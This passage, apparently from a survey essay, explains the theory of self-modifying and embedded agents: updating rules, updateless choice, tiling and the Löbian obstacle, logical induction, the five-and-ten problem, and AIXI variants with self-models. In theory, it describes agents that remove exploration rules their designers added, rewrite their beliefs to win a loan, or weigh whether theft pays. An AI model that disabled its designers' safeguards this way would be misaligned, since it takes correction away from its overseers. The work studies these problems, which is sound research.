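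An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but predicts the future as if its present policy will keep making the choices. Suppose the prospector gets a new site and a free test every year, and always starts with a credence of 0.3 in oil, so conditionalizing is worth 1.56 a year. If he is ignorant in this sense, he could install a policy that disregards the tests and still expect 1.56 a year, so he has no reason either to install it or to avoid it. Everitt and colleagues point out that agents designed on the assumption that their actions can't affect the agents themselves are typically ignorant in this sense.

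A realistic prospector sees that under the new policy he would never drill and would bring in 0, so he turns it down. Everitt and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Suppose an agent whose first policy is optimal by the realistic formula considers installing a policy under which it would choose a worse act after some observation. Because the agent's beliefs give every possible observation a positive probability, installing the new policy is worth strictly less than taking the same act in the world and keeping the old policy, so an agent that maximizes this value won't install it. The same argument applies to each later policy, so every later policy is optimal in the situations the agent actually reaches, though it may contain bad instructions for situations that never come up.

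Hibbard had already argued in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) that agents won't choose to modify their utility functions under some usual assumptions. According to Everitt and colleagues, his proof shows only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Ignorant agents also have such a policy, but they may still damage themselves because other policies look equally good to them. Everitt and colleagues' newer theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent.

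### An updating rule as part of a policy

These agents can rewrite their policies or their utility functions, but not their beliefs. We can still apply the theorem to updating rules, because a policy in this model specifies an act for every possible history, and a rule for learning from that history is part of the policy. Everitt and colleagues point out that a program using Q-learning, a standard method of learning from reward, constantly changes its behavior without ever modifying its policy in their sense.

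Suppose the agent could replace its whole belief scheme. The new scheme would lead to a policy, meaning certain acts after certain histories. A realistic agent would predict those acts and value them by its current beliefs. Everitt and colleagues treat a realistic agent's change of utility function the same way, as a choice of the policy that the new function would lead to. On this reading, a realistic agent would refuse to stop conditionalizing if stopping led to worse choices by its current beliefs.

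The theorem implies that the agent would preserve its behavior, but not necessarily its credences. For example, the agent might adopt the rule that moves its credence only halfway to the Bayesian answer, unless it expected to face decisions where that rule would lead to worse choices.

The theorem also assumes that an agent's self-modifications affect what it observes only through its acts. This excludes the case of the bank that lends only to confident prospectors, where a realistic agent with a credence of 0.3 would rewrite its beliefs to get the loan.

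An agent that keeps its updating rule also keeps its prior, even a bad one. The agent that starts with a credence of 0.01 in oil will keep its rule for the same reason as the agent that starts at 0.3. A designer might try to guard against this by adding a rule that makes the agent explore, as BayesExp does for AIXI. But Everitt and colleagues warn that exploration usually lowers expected utility by the agent's own beliefs, so a realistic agent may remove the added rule. The prospector with the dogmatic prior, who thinks drilling would ruin him, would disable any device that made him drill once a year.

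### When the agent optimizes imperfectly

The proof requires an agent that always finds the best option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose choices may fall short of the best by up to ε in expected discounted utility. They show that after t steps, the expected loss from that point on can be as large as

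ε/γ^(t−1)

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)δ at the start, so a large loss far enough in the future is small enough for the agent to overlook.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the prospector considers a policy that uses the yearly tests for 50 years and then disregards them. In year 51, he will lose everything the tests would have been worth from then on, which is 1.56/(1 − 0.9) = 15.6. Discounted to today, that loss is only about 0.08. If his calculations can be off by 0.1, he may install the policy.

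In the original model, where each step's utility is at most 1, an agent with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 can lose everything by step 67. With γ = 0.5, this can happen by step 9, because heavier discounting makes later losses negligible sooner.

The possible loss from errors in the agent's beliefs doesn't grow in this way. Suppose the agent optimizes perfectly, but its probabilities for the next observation may be wrong by up to 0.01. With γ = 0.9, Tětek and colleagues' limit on its loss is about 1.65 out of a possible 10, whether it has been running for one step or a thousand. The agent still makes the best choices according to its slightly wrong beliefs, and it recognizes that any rewriting that would make those choices worse is a mistake.

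These are worst cases, and most imperfect agents may do much better. The analysis also leaves out agents that know about their own errors and become more cautious about rewriting themselves. An agent that discounts because it really cares less about the distant future has no reason to object, since its loss measured at the start is never more than ε. The growing loss matters to someone who will depend on the agent later, or who added the discount only to simplify the calculations.

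### A prior that favors giving up updating

Even a perfect optimizer may want to stop acting on its updated beliefs. In counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, a predictor that is always right about the agent tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for 100. If the coin lands heads, the predictor pays the agent 10,000 only if the agent would have paid after tails.

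Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth 0. But suppose the coin lands tails and the agent conditionalizes. Its credence in heads falls to 0, paying is worth −100, and it refuses. An agent that knows this about itself before the toss values its own updating rule at 0, so it would rewrite itself to pay if it could.

This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that an act chosen after one result has no effect on what happens after another. Here the act the agent would choose after tails determines what it gets after heads. The model used by Everitt and colleagues also leaves out this kind of link, because it predicts each observation from what the agent has done, not from what it would have done after a different toss.

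The agent can pay without believing anything false. It can be certain that the coin landed tails and still hand over the money, as long as it doesn't base its choice on that certainty. It could also sign a binding contract before the toss, but only if it foresaw the offer.

### Updateless choice

Wei Dai proposed a decision theory in 2009 that makes such contracts unnecessary. An updateless agent asks which act it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. In the first version, it responds to an observation o with the act a that maximizes

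E_P[U | the agent does a after observing o]

where P is its original prior, not the result of conditionalizing on o. In counterfactual mugging, this is 4,950 for paying and 0 for refusing, so the agent pays.

Dai found in 2010 that this version can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round and asks again. The agent gets 10 if it presses green both times, 5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability r to pressing red in the other round, green is worth 10(1 − r) and red is worth 5r. It therefore presses red if r is above 2/3, and it may do so in both rounds. Dai's second version maximizes V_P over whole policies, and so selects the policy of pressing green both times.

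An updateless agent still responds to evidence. In the drilling problem with a free test, an updateless prospector acts exactly like one who conditionalizes. The two rules recommend different acts only when what the agent does after one observation affects what happens after a different observation.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) shows how fine this distinction can be. Suppose the predictor's coin may be biased, with every bias equally likely at first, and the agent sees some practice tosses before the real one. In one version, the predictor asks what the agent would do after exactly those practice tosses. With the payoffs above, the agent should treat the tosses as evidence about the bias and pay unless the probability of tails is above about 0.99. In another version, the predictor rewards the agent according to how likely it was to pay across all the sequences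 of practice tosses it might have seen. In that case, the agent should pay regardless of which tosses it saw.

### Keeping a poor prior

An updateless agent needs a prior good enough to justify keeping it for these linked decisions. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* illustrates the danger with a prior that gives some probability to being born in a world of lizards instead of on Earth. The lizards reward agents whose policy is to act on their updated beliefs everywhere else. Suppose the prior gives this world a probability of 0.01, and the lizards pay 1,000,000 to an agent that would refuse the mugging on Earth. Under this prior, refusing has an expected value of 10,000 and paying has one of about 4,900. So the agent refuses, and it keeps refusing even after a lifetime on Earth without seeing a lizard. An agent that conditionalized would soon stop taking the lizards into account.

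One reader objected that ordinary Bayesian agents have similar problems. For example, someone might start out nearly certain that a god rewards people after death for never eating apples. The essay's author replied that a conditionalizer can change its probability for such a god if it finds relevant evidence, while an updateless agent always uses the probability it started with. The difference matters little if the god leaves no evidence, but it does matter in the case of the lizards.

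A second example shows what an agent can lose by not learning. Suppose the coin lands tails, and the predictor returns every week to ask for another 100 because of the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have brought 10,000 every week. Under the original prior, paying still has an expected value of 4,950 each week, so the updateless agent pays forever. The predictor could use a distant binary digit of π instead of a coin. After working out the digit, the agent would still pay for the sake of an outcome it now knows was mathematically impossible.

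The essay proposes a condition called learning-UDT, where UDT stands for updateless decision theory. P_0 is the agent's original prior, and P_n is the result of updating it on the first n observations. For every n, there must be a time after which all the agent's choices are best according to updateless choice with P_n as the prior. This includes P_0, so the recommendations of the original prior and of each updated one must eventually agree.

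In the repeated mugging, P_0 favors paying every week, while beliefs that include the toss favor refusing every week, so no agent can meet the condition there. The condition can hold only if such links between outcomes eventually stop affecting decisions. The essay compares this requirement with the assumption, common in theories of learning, that no mistake is permanent. It leaves open whether a prior can satisfy the condition and still be broad enough for the agent to learn what kind of problem it faces.

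A related condition, eventual learning, changes the decision rule instead. The agent chooses updatelessly but replaces its prior from time to time with more recent beliefs, so that it eventually takes every observation into account. Suppose it uses beliefs that are always a year old. If the predictor tosses a new coin every week, the agent always pays, because its year-old beliefs give the new coin even odds. If the predictor keeps using the same coin, the agent pays for a year, loses 5,200 and then stops. Eventual learning sets no minimum delay, so an agent that updates on everything immediately also satisfies it.

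By the original prior, the agent is wrong to stop paying after a year, because every later week of paying is still worth 4,950. An agent that could rewrite itself at the start would therefore remove the delayed updating and become fully updateless. The essay has an imaginary critic raise this objection and replies that a reason that comes from the prior isn't necessarily a good one. Suppose engineers have narrowed the prior they want a machine to use down to two candidates. One would lead to a catastrophe by the standards of the other, and the machine will be able to work out which one the engineers really hold. They would want it to find this out and switch to that prior, instead of compromising between the two forever.

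In the example, the engineers have a good reason to build a machine that learns. But they have beliefs of their own, which let them see that the machine's starting prior may be wrong. Unless that prior already includes this doubt and a way to respond to it, the machine will calculate that the engineers have made it worse.

Another suggestion is to treat the choice as a bargain between the possible outcomes. Suppose the predictor will come five times and the agent starts with 500. If it says yes k times, it ends up with 500 + 10,000k after heads and 500 − 100k after tails. One standard model of bargaining maximizes the product of the two amounts. The product is 4.2 million for one yes, 6.15 million for two and 6.1 million for three, so the agent pays twice and then refuses. Maximizing expected money by the prior would require it to pay all five times, which would leave it with nothing after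 tails. The essay offers this only as a toy calculation, and an outcome is represented in the bargaining only if the agent has already decided how much that outcome should count.

### Why proof isn't enough for trust

Updateless choice removes one motive for self-modification, but the agent also has to believe that its later versions will reason well. One way to be sure is to require a proof, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility.

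This becomes difficult when the agent builds a successor that also relies on proofs. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove from its axioms that the act is safe, and it wants to build a successor with the same axioms and rule. The successor is useful because it will find proofs that the agent hasn't found yet. To prove that building it is safe, the agent needs to know in advance that whatever the successor proves will be true. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls the difficulty of establishing this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

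In symbols, the agent wants to prove

□φ → φ

for every claim φ, where □φ means that the axioms prove φ. By Löb's theorem, a system strong enough to reason about its own proofs can prove this only for claims that it can already prove. So the agent can vouch for the successor's conclusion that an act is safe only if it could have proved the same thing itself.

If φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, the formula amounts to the claim that the axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. The agent can avoid this obstacle by giving its successor weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

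Researchers call an agent's design "tiling" if an agent with that design sees no gain in replacing itself with one that reasons differently. Such a design would repeat from each agent to its successor, like tiles across a floor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling in 2013 for agents that rely on proof. That same year, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, which suggested that an agent might be able to trust its successors without being certain of them.

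### Trusting later credences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner with this kind of trust. It assigns probabilities to mathematical claims while a slower process proves theorems one at a time. We can think of each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. The prices must not let any trader with an efficiently computable strategy make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, the reasoner learns to give a probability of about 10 percent to a very distant digit of π being 7, if nobody has a quick way to predict such digits. It can later compute the digit and revise the probability.

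*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) separates two things such a reasoner might expect of its later credences. The first is that they will on average equal its present ones, which is a form of the reflection principle for an agent that learns by thinking. This is too weak to count as trust. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.5 in a claim and expects to be certain tomorrow of the wrong answer. Its later credence will be 0 if the claim is true and 1 if it is false, which still averages 0.5, but the agent would be wise to stop its later self from acting.

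Trust requires the agent to treat a high later credence in a claim φ as evidence for φ. If it learned that its later credence in φ would be above p, its present credence in φ should be at least p. But this can't hold exactly for every claim. Let φ be the claim "my later credence in this claim will be below p". If the later credence is above p, φ is false, so on learning this the agent's present credence in φ should be close to 0.

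A logical inductor, as the paper calls a reasoner of this kind, avoids the paradox by looking at its later credences with limited precision. Instead of asking whether the later credence is above p, it uses a weight that is 0 up to p and rises gradually to 1 at p + δ. With p = 0.6 and δ = 0.05, a later credence of 0.62 gets a weight of 0.4. The self-trust theorem is

E_now[truth of φ × weight] ≳ p × E_now[weight]

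where the truth of φ is 1 or 0, and ≳ allows an error that shrinks to zero over time. In other words, on average over the cases that get weight, the agent expects φ to be true at least about as often as p requires. The paradoxical claim does no harm because the reasoner's credence in it settles close to p, where the weight is close to 0.

This is a much better result than proof-based agents can get, because the reasoner trusts conclusions it hasn't reached yet. But it holds only in the long run, and Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues set no limit on how long convergence may take. The result also covers only whether claims are true. A logical inductor doesn't make decisions, so an agent that wants to trust its later choices needs something more.

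### Trusting later choices

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport try to prove that updateless agents tile. They compare each act that modifies the agent with an outwardly identical act that doesn't, such as a robot pretending to solder its own circuits. They also require a fair world, in which an agent's results depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. Counterfactual mugging is fair in this sense because the predictor responds only to whether the agent would pay, but the bank isn't, because it rewards a credence even if the prospector acts the same at the well.

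In a fair world, where policies that produce the same outward behavior are worth the same, an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. This is because for any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behavior without it. Demski and colleagues don't find this proof very satisfying, because the agent makes only one decision and has no later decisions to trust. They want a theorem that respects Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do.

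Demski and colleagues then consider Dai's first version, in which the agent chooses one act at a time. Their first proof for it assumes that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, the agent also rates each of that policy's acts at least as highly as its own. This assumption excludes agents that press the red button twice. Demski and colleagues concede that the assumption also comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the agent trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that it considers its own decisions good.

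Their main theorem replaces this with five assumptions. Suppose the prospector can set a switch in the morning that will force him to drill if the evening's test is positive. Given his credence of 0.3, drilling after a positive result is worth 1.56. The argument that he has no reason to set the switch goes as follows.

1. By Limited Self-Modification, the switch changes exactly one later choice. By Fine-Grained Fairness, setting it is worth the same as only pretending to set it and drilling after a positive result anyway.
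2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary morning act and an evening act.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, he expects at least as much from the best morning act followed by "whichever evening act belongs to the best combination", even if he hasn't worked out which act that is.
4. By Action Coordination, he is certain that this evening act is also the one that will look best when he considers the evening's choice by itself.
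5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, he is certain that he will choose the act that looks best in that way. Step 3 therefore gives the value of choosing the best ordinary act this morning and leaving the evening's choice to himself.

The third step assumes that the prospector trusts his later choice. Suppose he knows that he will take whichever evening act his calculation ranks first, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it will rank leaving first. He then values his evening choice at 0.9 × 1.56, or about 1.40, and the switch at 1.56, so he should set the switch. Faith in Joint Argmax rules out this doubt by requiring him to value an act described only as "the best one" at least as highly as the best act he could name. An agent that expects its later calculations to correct its present mistakes might reasonably meet this requirement, but one that expects to be tired or confused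 would not.

Demski and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. A working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, proposes to let the assumption fail by up to ε. The argument uses the assumption only once, so the agent would then gain at most ε from modifying itself, which is easy to verify from the five steps. The note also claims that learning can reduce the average error to zero under additional conditions, but this claim still needs to be checked.

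Fine-Grained Fairness is also a strong assumption. A reader of *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* objected that forcing an act in advance and choosing it later may be evidence of different things. A person deciding how to program a machine is likely to decide as other people would. If the machine instead makes the decision a thousand years later, using an enormous computer, its choice will probably resemble those of other such machines. If the outcome depends on what similar agents decide, the programmer may have a reason not to leave the choice to the machine. The reply was that a tiling theorem always needs some assumptions, and that this is the kind to expect.

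The theorem also doesn't fully cover updating rules, because Limited Self-Modification lets the agent change only one later choice at a time, while a new updating rule may change every choice the agent will ever make. Demski and colleagues think they can relax this restriction considerably, though they expect some limit to remain for agents that learn. An agent can try a new rule for a year and compare the results, but it can't test a permanent change this way because it will never have seen all the consequences.

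## How can an agent hold beliefs about a choice it is still making?

To calculate V_P(s), the value of a belief scheme s, we need to know what the agent will do if it runs s. An outside observer can find out by reading s and following its instructions. But an agent judging its own scheme is running that scheme while it calculates, so the beliefs it uses to evaluate the scheme must include a self-model, which predicts the agent's own actions. For example, the prospector needed a self-model to work out the value of the seismic test.

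Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent can't contain a complete model of itself, because the model would have to be as big as the agent. A rough self-model is often good enough for predicting later choices. The choice the agent is making now is harder to predict, because the prediction can become a reason for making that choice.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this difficulty using the example of an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent knows its own program and the program that describes the world, so it has no uncertainty about the facts. It receives $10 if its program returns 10, and $5 if its program returns 5.

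The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it proves one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. An agent with enough time to search will always take the 5, even though the 10 is worth more.

Let Z be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

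1. Suppose Z has a proof that the agent's search will reach.
2. The agent finds the proof and, because 5 is more than 0, takes the 5.
3. It then gets 5, so the first half of Z is true.
4. It doesn't take the 10. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the second half of Z is true as well.
5. Therefore, if Z has a proof, Z is true. The agent can follow steps 1 to 4 itself, so it can prove this.
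6. By Löb's theorem, which also caused trouble for agents that wanted to trust their successors' proofs, a system that can prove "if Z has a proof, Z is true" can prove Z.

So the agent finds a proof of Z and takes the 5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Everything the agent has proved is true, including the prediction that it will take the 5. Its mistake, which thinking for longer doesn't fix, is to treat Z as information about what the 10 is worth. "If I take the 10, I get 0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the 10, which also makes "if I take the 10, I get a million" true.

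This agent is biased because it takes the 5 when it finds a suitable proof and the 10 by default. We could remove the bias by having it search for proofs about what the two actions lead to, shortest first, and take the action that the first proof favors. In the simple world above, it then takes the 10, because the true consequences have a very short proof. But if we replace the world's program with a more complicated one that provably gives the same results, the proof of the true consequences gets longer while a spurious proof hardly does. The shortest proof is then spurious.

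People don't seem to have this problem. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may have absurd beliefs about what taking the $5 would involve, such as that she would have to be blind. These beliefs do no harm because she is right about which bill is better. The formal agent has absurd beliefs about the better bill, so it never takes it.

The problem also looks easier from outside than it does to the agent. We wrote the world's program with a slot for the agent, so we can put in one agent that takes the 5 and another that takes the 10, and compare what they get. The formula for V_P(s) likewise depends on our being able to put in different schemes. The agent can't observe any such slot, only a world that contains one agent, which will do one thing.

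### Doubt and experiment

An agent can't condition on an action to which it assigns probability zero. A little doubt about what it will do makes conditioning possible, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that doubt doesn't make the result sensible. In their example, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits and made it insane. When the agent considers what would happen if it went right, it is therefore considering what would happen if it were insane.

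Suppose the left path is worth 5, the right path is worth 10 to a healthy agent, and a damaged agent that went right would lose 100. The agent goes right only if it is damaged, so it values going right at −100 and goes left. Its self-model is accurate, yet it gets 5 instead of 10 every time. Doubt doesn't reliably remove spurious proofs either, because an agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can often reason in the same way about the case where it does.

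A stronger remedy is to make the agent try every action now and then. For example, a rule could make it do something else whenever it is too sure of what it will do. If it faces similar choices often enough, it will learn what the right path is like for a healthy agent. The agent must not be able to predict when these experiments will happen, or it could treat them as a special case and fail to apply what it learned to its ordinary choices.

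Even then, an action can have different results when it is a rare surprise than when it is a habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer may not foresee a random theft, or may see no point in punishing a single anomaly, so the agent's experiments may suggest that stealing is worthwhile. But if stealing were its normal policy, the interviewer would see that in the code and hire someone else.

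### Treating one's own acts as evidence

An agent can assign probabilities to its own actions along with everything else, instead of searching for proofs. Each of its hypotheses then describes a whole history, including what the agent does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls such a hypothesis a universe. To choose an act, the agent has to predict from its universes what would follow from each possible act. It can use either the evidential or the causal calculation. Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter extended both to sequences of decisions in 2015.

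When a sequential evidential agent takes an act, it gives more weight to the universes that predicted that act. A sequential causal agent changes the weights only in response to what it observes.

For example, suppose the prospector is working in a new region and considers two universes.

| Universe | Chance that he drills at a given site | Chance of oil if he drills |
|---|---|---|
| Rich region | 0.8 | 0.6 |
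| Poor region | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If he gives the two universes equal weight, the chance of oil on the causal calculation is 0.35. Drilling is then worth −0.4, so he leaves. On the evidential calculation, drilling would raise the weight of the rich universe to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, so the chance of oil given that he drills is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. Drilling is then worth 2, so he drills.

Suppose only one well in ten strikes oil, and his first well is dry. A dry well is 4/9 as likely in the rich universe as in the poor one, but his decision to drill was four times as likely. Together they multiply the odds of the rich universe by 16/9. He is now more confident that the region is rich than he was before he drilled, and he values drilling the next well at about 2.6. He will keep drilling and lose 4.4 per well on average, because he treats each decision to drill as stronger evidence for the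 rich universe than a dry well is against it. The causal calculation avoids this mistake, since his decision to drill doesn't change the weights.

The evidential calculation goes wrong here because neither universe describes him correctly. He drills whenever his calculation favors it, not at a fixed rate of four times in five or one time in five. He could add universes in which he always drills, and after enough dry wells he would conclude that the region is poor. But he would then stop drilling, so those universes would be wrong about him too. A universe that stays correct has to describe how he reasons from his hypotheses, and it has to be one of those hypotheses itself.

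Game theorists say that an agent's beliefs have a grain of truth if they give some positive probability to the process that actually generates what the agent sees. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if such an agent conditionalizes, it will almost certainly come to predict the future as well as if it knew the truth.

The condition is hard to meet when agents predict each other. Suppose two players each have a list of policies the other might follow, and each calculates the best response to that list. If the first player's best policy isn't on the second player's list, the second can add it. But this may change the second player's best policy, which the first must then add, and so on. Only a fixed point avoids this regress, meaning a set of hypotheses that already includes the agents who reason with it.

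### Joint AIXI

AIXI's original hypotheses describe how the world responds to its actions but not where the actions come from. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the most direct way of adding a self-model. In its Joint AIXI, each hypothesis generates the whole history, actions and percepts alike, and a universal prior covers all hypotheses that a program can approximate from below. The agent plans as AIXI does but uses the evidential calculation, so its past and present actions affect the weights of its hypotheses. It doesn't condition on the actions it intends to take later, which Wyeth and Hutter call somewhat short-sighted.

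Joint AIXI's own behavior isn't one of its hypotheses, because it picks the best action rather than sampling one from its beliefs, and finding the best action is a harder computation than any of its hypotheses can perform. Its beliefs therefore lack a grain of truth, and the Blackwell and Dubins theorem doesn't apply. Wyeth and Hutter instead ask what the agent can learn about the world if an adversary chooses its actions.

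It can fail to learn even a very simple environment, in which each reward copies the agent's last action, 0 or 1. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability it gives to the next copy falls below some fixed level less than 1 infinitely often, so the probability it gives to all the copies so far shrinks to zero. Under the original AIXI's beliefs, that probability stays above a fixed positive number, because one of AIXI's hypotheses is that the reward copies the action, and that hypothesis doesn't depend on who chooses the actions.

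Some programs behind a universal prior stop without producing another symbol, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that if these probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, Joint AIXI learns every computable environment that involves no chance. The probability Joint AIXI gives to the correct next percept approaches 1, whatever actions the adversary chooses. They doubt that this extends to environments with chance events, but the question is open.

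Neither result shows whether Joint AIXI acts well. It may never choose the sequence of actions that prevents it from learning, but nobody has shown that it will learn to predict its own actions. Even the positive result covers only percepts that follow actions the agent actually takes. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that takes the 5 could perfectly predict that it will get 5 and still be wrong about what it would get by taking the 10.

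Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that uses the same hypotheses but reweights them only by how well they predict percepts. The prospector would then learn about the region from his dry wells but not from his own decisions to drill. This mixture's percept predictions can be at most a fixed amount worse than those of either AIXI's original beliefs or Joint AIXI's.

### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, keep beliefs about the agent separate from beliefs about the world. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has one mixture of hypotheses about its environment, which it updates on percepts, and another about which policy it is running, which it updates on its own actions. After a history h, it chooses

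a = arg max_a Q(h, a)

where Q(h, a) is the expected reward from taking action a now and afterward behaving as the self-model predicts. AIXI searches through every later choice as well, while Self-AIXI maximizes only over the present one.

This can still lead to good long-term plans. Each choice is at least as good as the behavior the self-model predicted. The self-model learns from the choice and predicts better behavior in the future, which makes the next estimate of Q more ambitious. Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between AIXI's value and Self-AIXI's goes to zero, with both values calculated from AIXI's beliefs, if three conditions hold:

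- The true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.
- The agent's own policy is among the policies in its self-model.
- The agent is "sensible off-policy", meaning roughly that an action it doesn't take wouldn't leave it much further from the best achievable value than the action it does take.

They assume the second condition and only conjecture that the third holds, apart from some exotic classes of environments. In the third, "much further" means by a factor of 1/γ or more, where γ is the discount factor. If the factor is at most 1 + α, and no single change of action would gain more than β on average, the agent's expected shortfall is less than

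β/(1 − γ(1 + α))

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, this is about 18β, so the shortfall disappears as the gains from single changes do.

The prospector's case illustrates why the third condition matters. Suppose he considers a new site each year, always with a credence of 0.3 that it has oil, and the 80 percent test now costs 1. If he drills only after a positive result, the test is worth 1.56 before its price. His self-model gives equal weight to two policies. He never buys the test under either, but if he had a result, he would drill only if it was positive under one policy and leave regardless under the other. Buying the test is therefore worth 0.5 × 1.56 − 1 = −0.22, so he doesn't buy it.

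If he got a positive result, drilling would be the best single act and he would do it. So by his own beliefs about the oil, the test is worth 0.56 net of its price. But he never finds this out, because under both policies he doesn't buy the test, which matches what he does, so their weights stay equal. He predicts his own behavior correctly every year and still values the test wrongly. If the test cost 0.5, he would buy it, see himself use the result and correct his self-model.

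Catt and colleagues also tested an approximation of Self-AIXI on five small tasks. A standard approximation of AIXI estimates the value of an action by simulating what might follow if its own later actions were random. They replaced the random actions with predictions from a learned self-model. After 10,000 steps, the agent with the self-model had an average reward of 1.08 in a maze, 0.5 in a task called Tiger, and 0.24 on a small grid, compared with −1.0, −0.29, and 0 for the standard agent. The two agents did about equally well in simple versions of poker and rock-paper-scissors. The results come from a single run per task, but they fit the idea that a self-model saves effort in planning.

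### Reflective oracles

An agent can be sure of a grain of truth only if its hypotheses include agents like itself. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Ordinarily, an oracle can answer questions about programs, but not about programs that consult it. Questions about those programs require a second oracle, questions about programs that consult the second require a third, and so on without end.

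In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described an exception called a reflective oracle. The oracle takes a number q and a program that may itself consult the oracle, and returns whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above q.

This seems to allow a contradiction, since a program could ask whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2 and then do the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids this by answering such questions at random. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and either answer is acceptable when the probability equals the threshold q, which is 1/2 here. Mennen's repair for Alice's promotion similarly settled on the point where her prospects jumped.

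Reflective AIXI plans as AIXI does, but its hypotheses cover every environment that a program with a reflective oracle can simulate. Such programs can also compute the agent's own choices, so its hypotheses include environments containing other agents of its kind, as Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016. Catt and colleagues had to assume a class of policies that includes Self-AIXI's own, but the same method can supply one.

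Reflective AIXI's hypotheses include its own behavior, so it has no reason to treat its actions as an adversary's. Wyeth and Hutter think it is an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, mainly because a program can approximate some reflective oracle, and therefore the agent itself, better and better the longer it runs. But the ideal agent still has unlimited computing power. As Demski and Garrabrant note, it knows all the consequences of its beliefs, so it never has to act before it has finished thinking. Wyeth and Hutter add that it isn't clear how such an agent would treat improvements to its own reasoning.

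A grain of truth makes the agent's predictions accurate for the history that actually occurs. Whether accurate predictions lead to good choices depends on what the agent already knows. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who see all of each other's moves in a repeated game and know their own payoffs. If their beliefs have a grain of truth, they eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by being the only one to change policy. But if players have to learn their payoffs from experience, they may keep believing that some untried action would be disastrous.

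### Updating on one's own choices

The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* have a single set of beliefs over universes, which they update on both their actions and their percepts. These beliefs have two parts, a self-model ρ(a | past) that predicts the next action and an environment model ρ(e | past, a) that predicts what will follow it. To find its best response, the agent replaces the self-model with a policy π and keeps the environment model. The probability of a history is then the product, over all its steps, of

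π(a | past) × ρ(e | past, a)

and the agent picks the π with the highest expected reward. It doesn't ask what it is likely to do later, because it treats every later action as open. The self-model still affects the result indirectly. A universe gains weight from an action if it gave that action a higher probability than the self-model did, and it loses weight if it gave a lower one.

This matters most when the world contains similar agents. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent assigns probability m to its opponent making the same choice. The evidential calculation gives cooperating an expected utility of 2m and defecting m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m, so the agent cooperates if m is above 0.75. The causal calculation uses a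 fixed probability c that the opponent cooperates. Cooperating then has an expected utility of 2c and defecting 1 + 2c, so defecting is always better by 1.

An agent whose prior treats its policy and its environment as independent behaves exactly like an agent that leaves itself out of its model. But the paper proves that a universal prior over universes always makes them dependent. A universe full of similar agents has a shorter description than one where every agent is different, so the prior gives it more weight.

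The paper also proves that if the agent's beliefs have a grain of truth, its predictions of both actions and percepts converge to the truth. The self-model therefore comes to match the best response, even though the agent ignores it when planning. The true universe includes the agent, so it depends on the agent's prior. A different prior would lead to different actions, and so to a different universe for the prior to cover. So that the prior can cover the universe it helps produce, the paper extends reflective oracles to universes and constructs the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that programs among its own hypotheses can consult.

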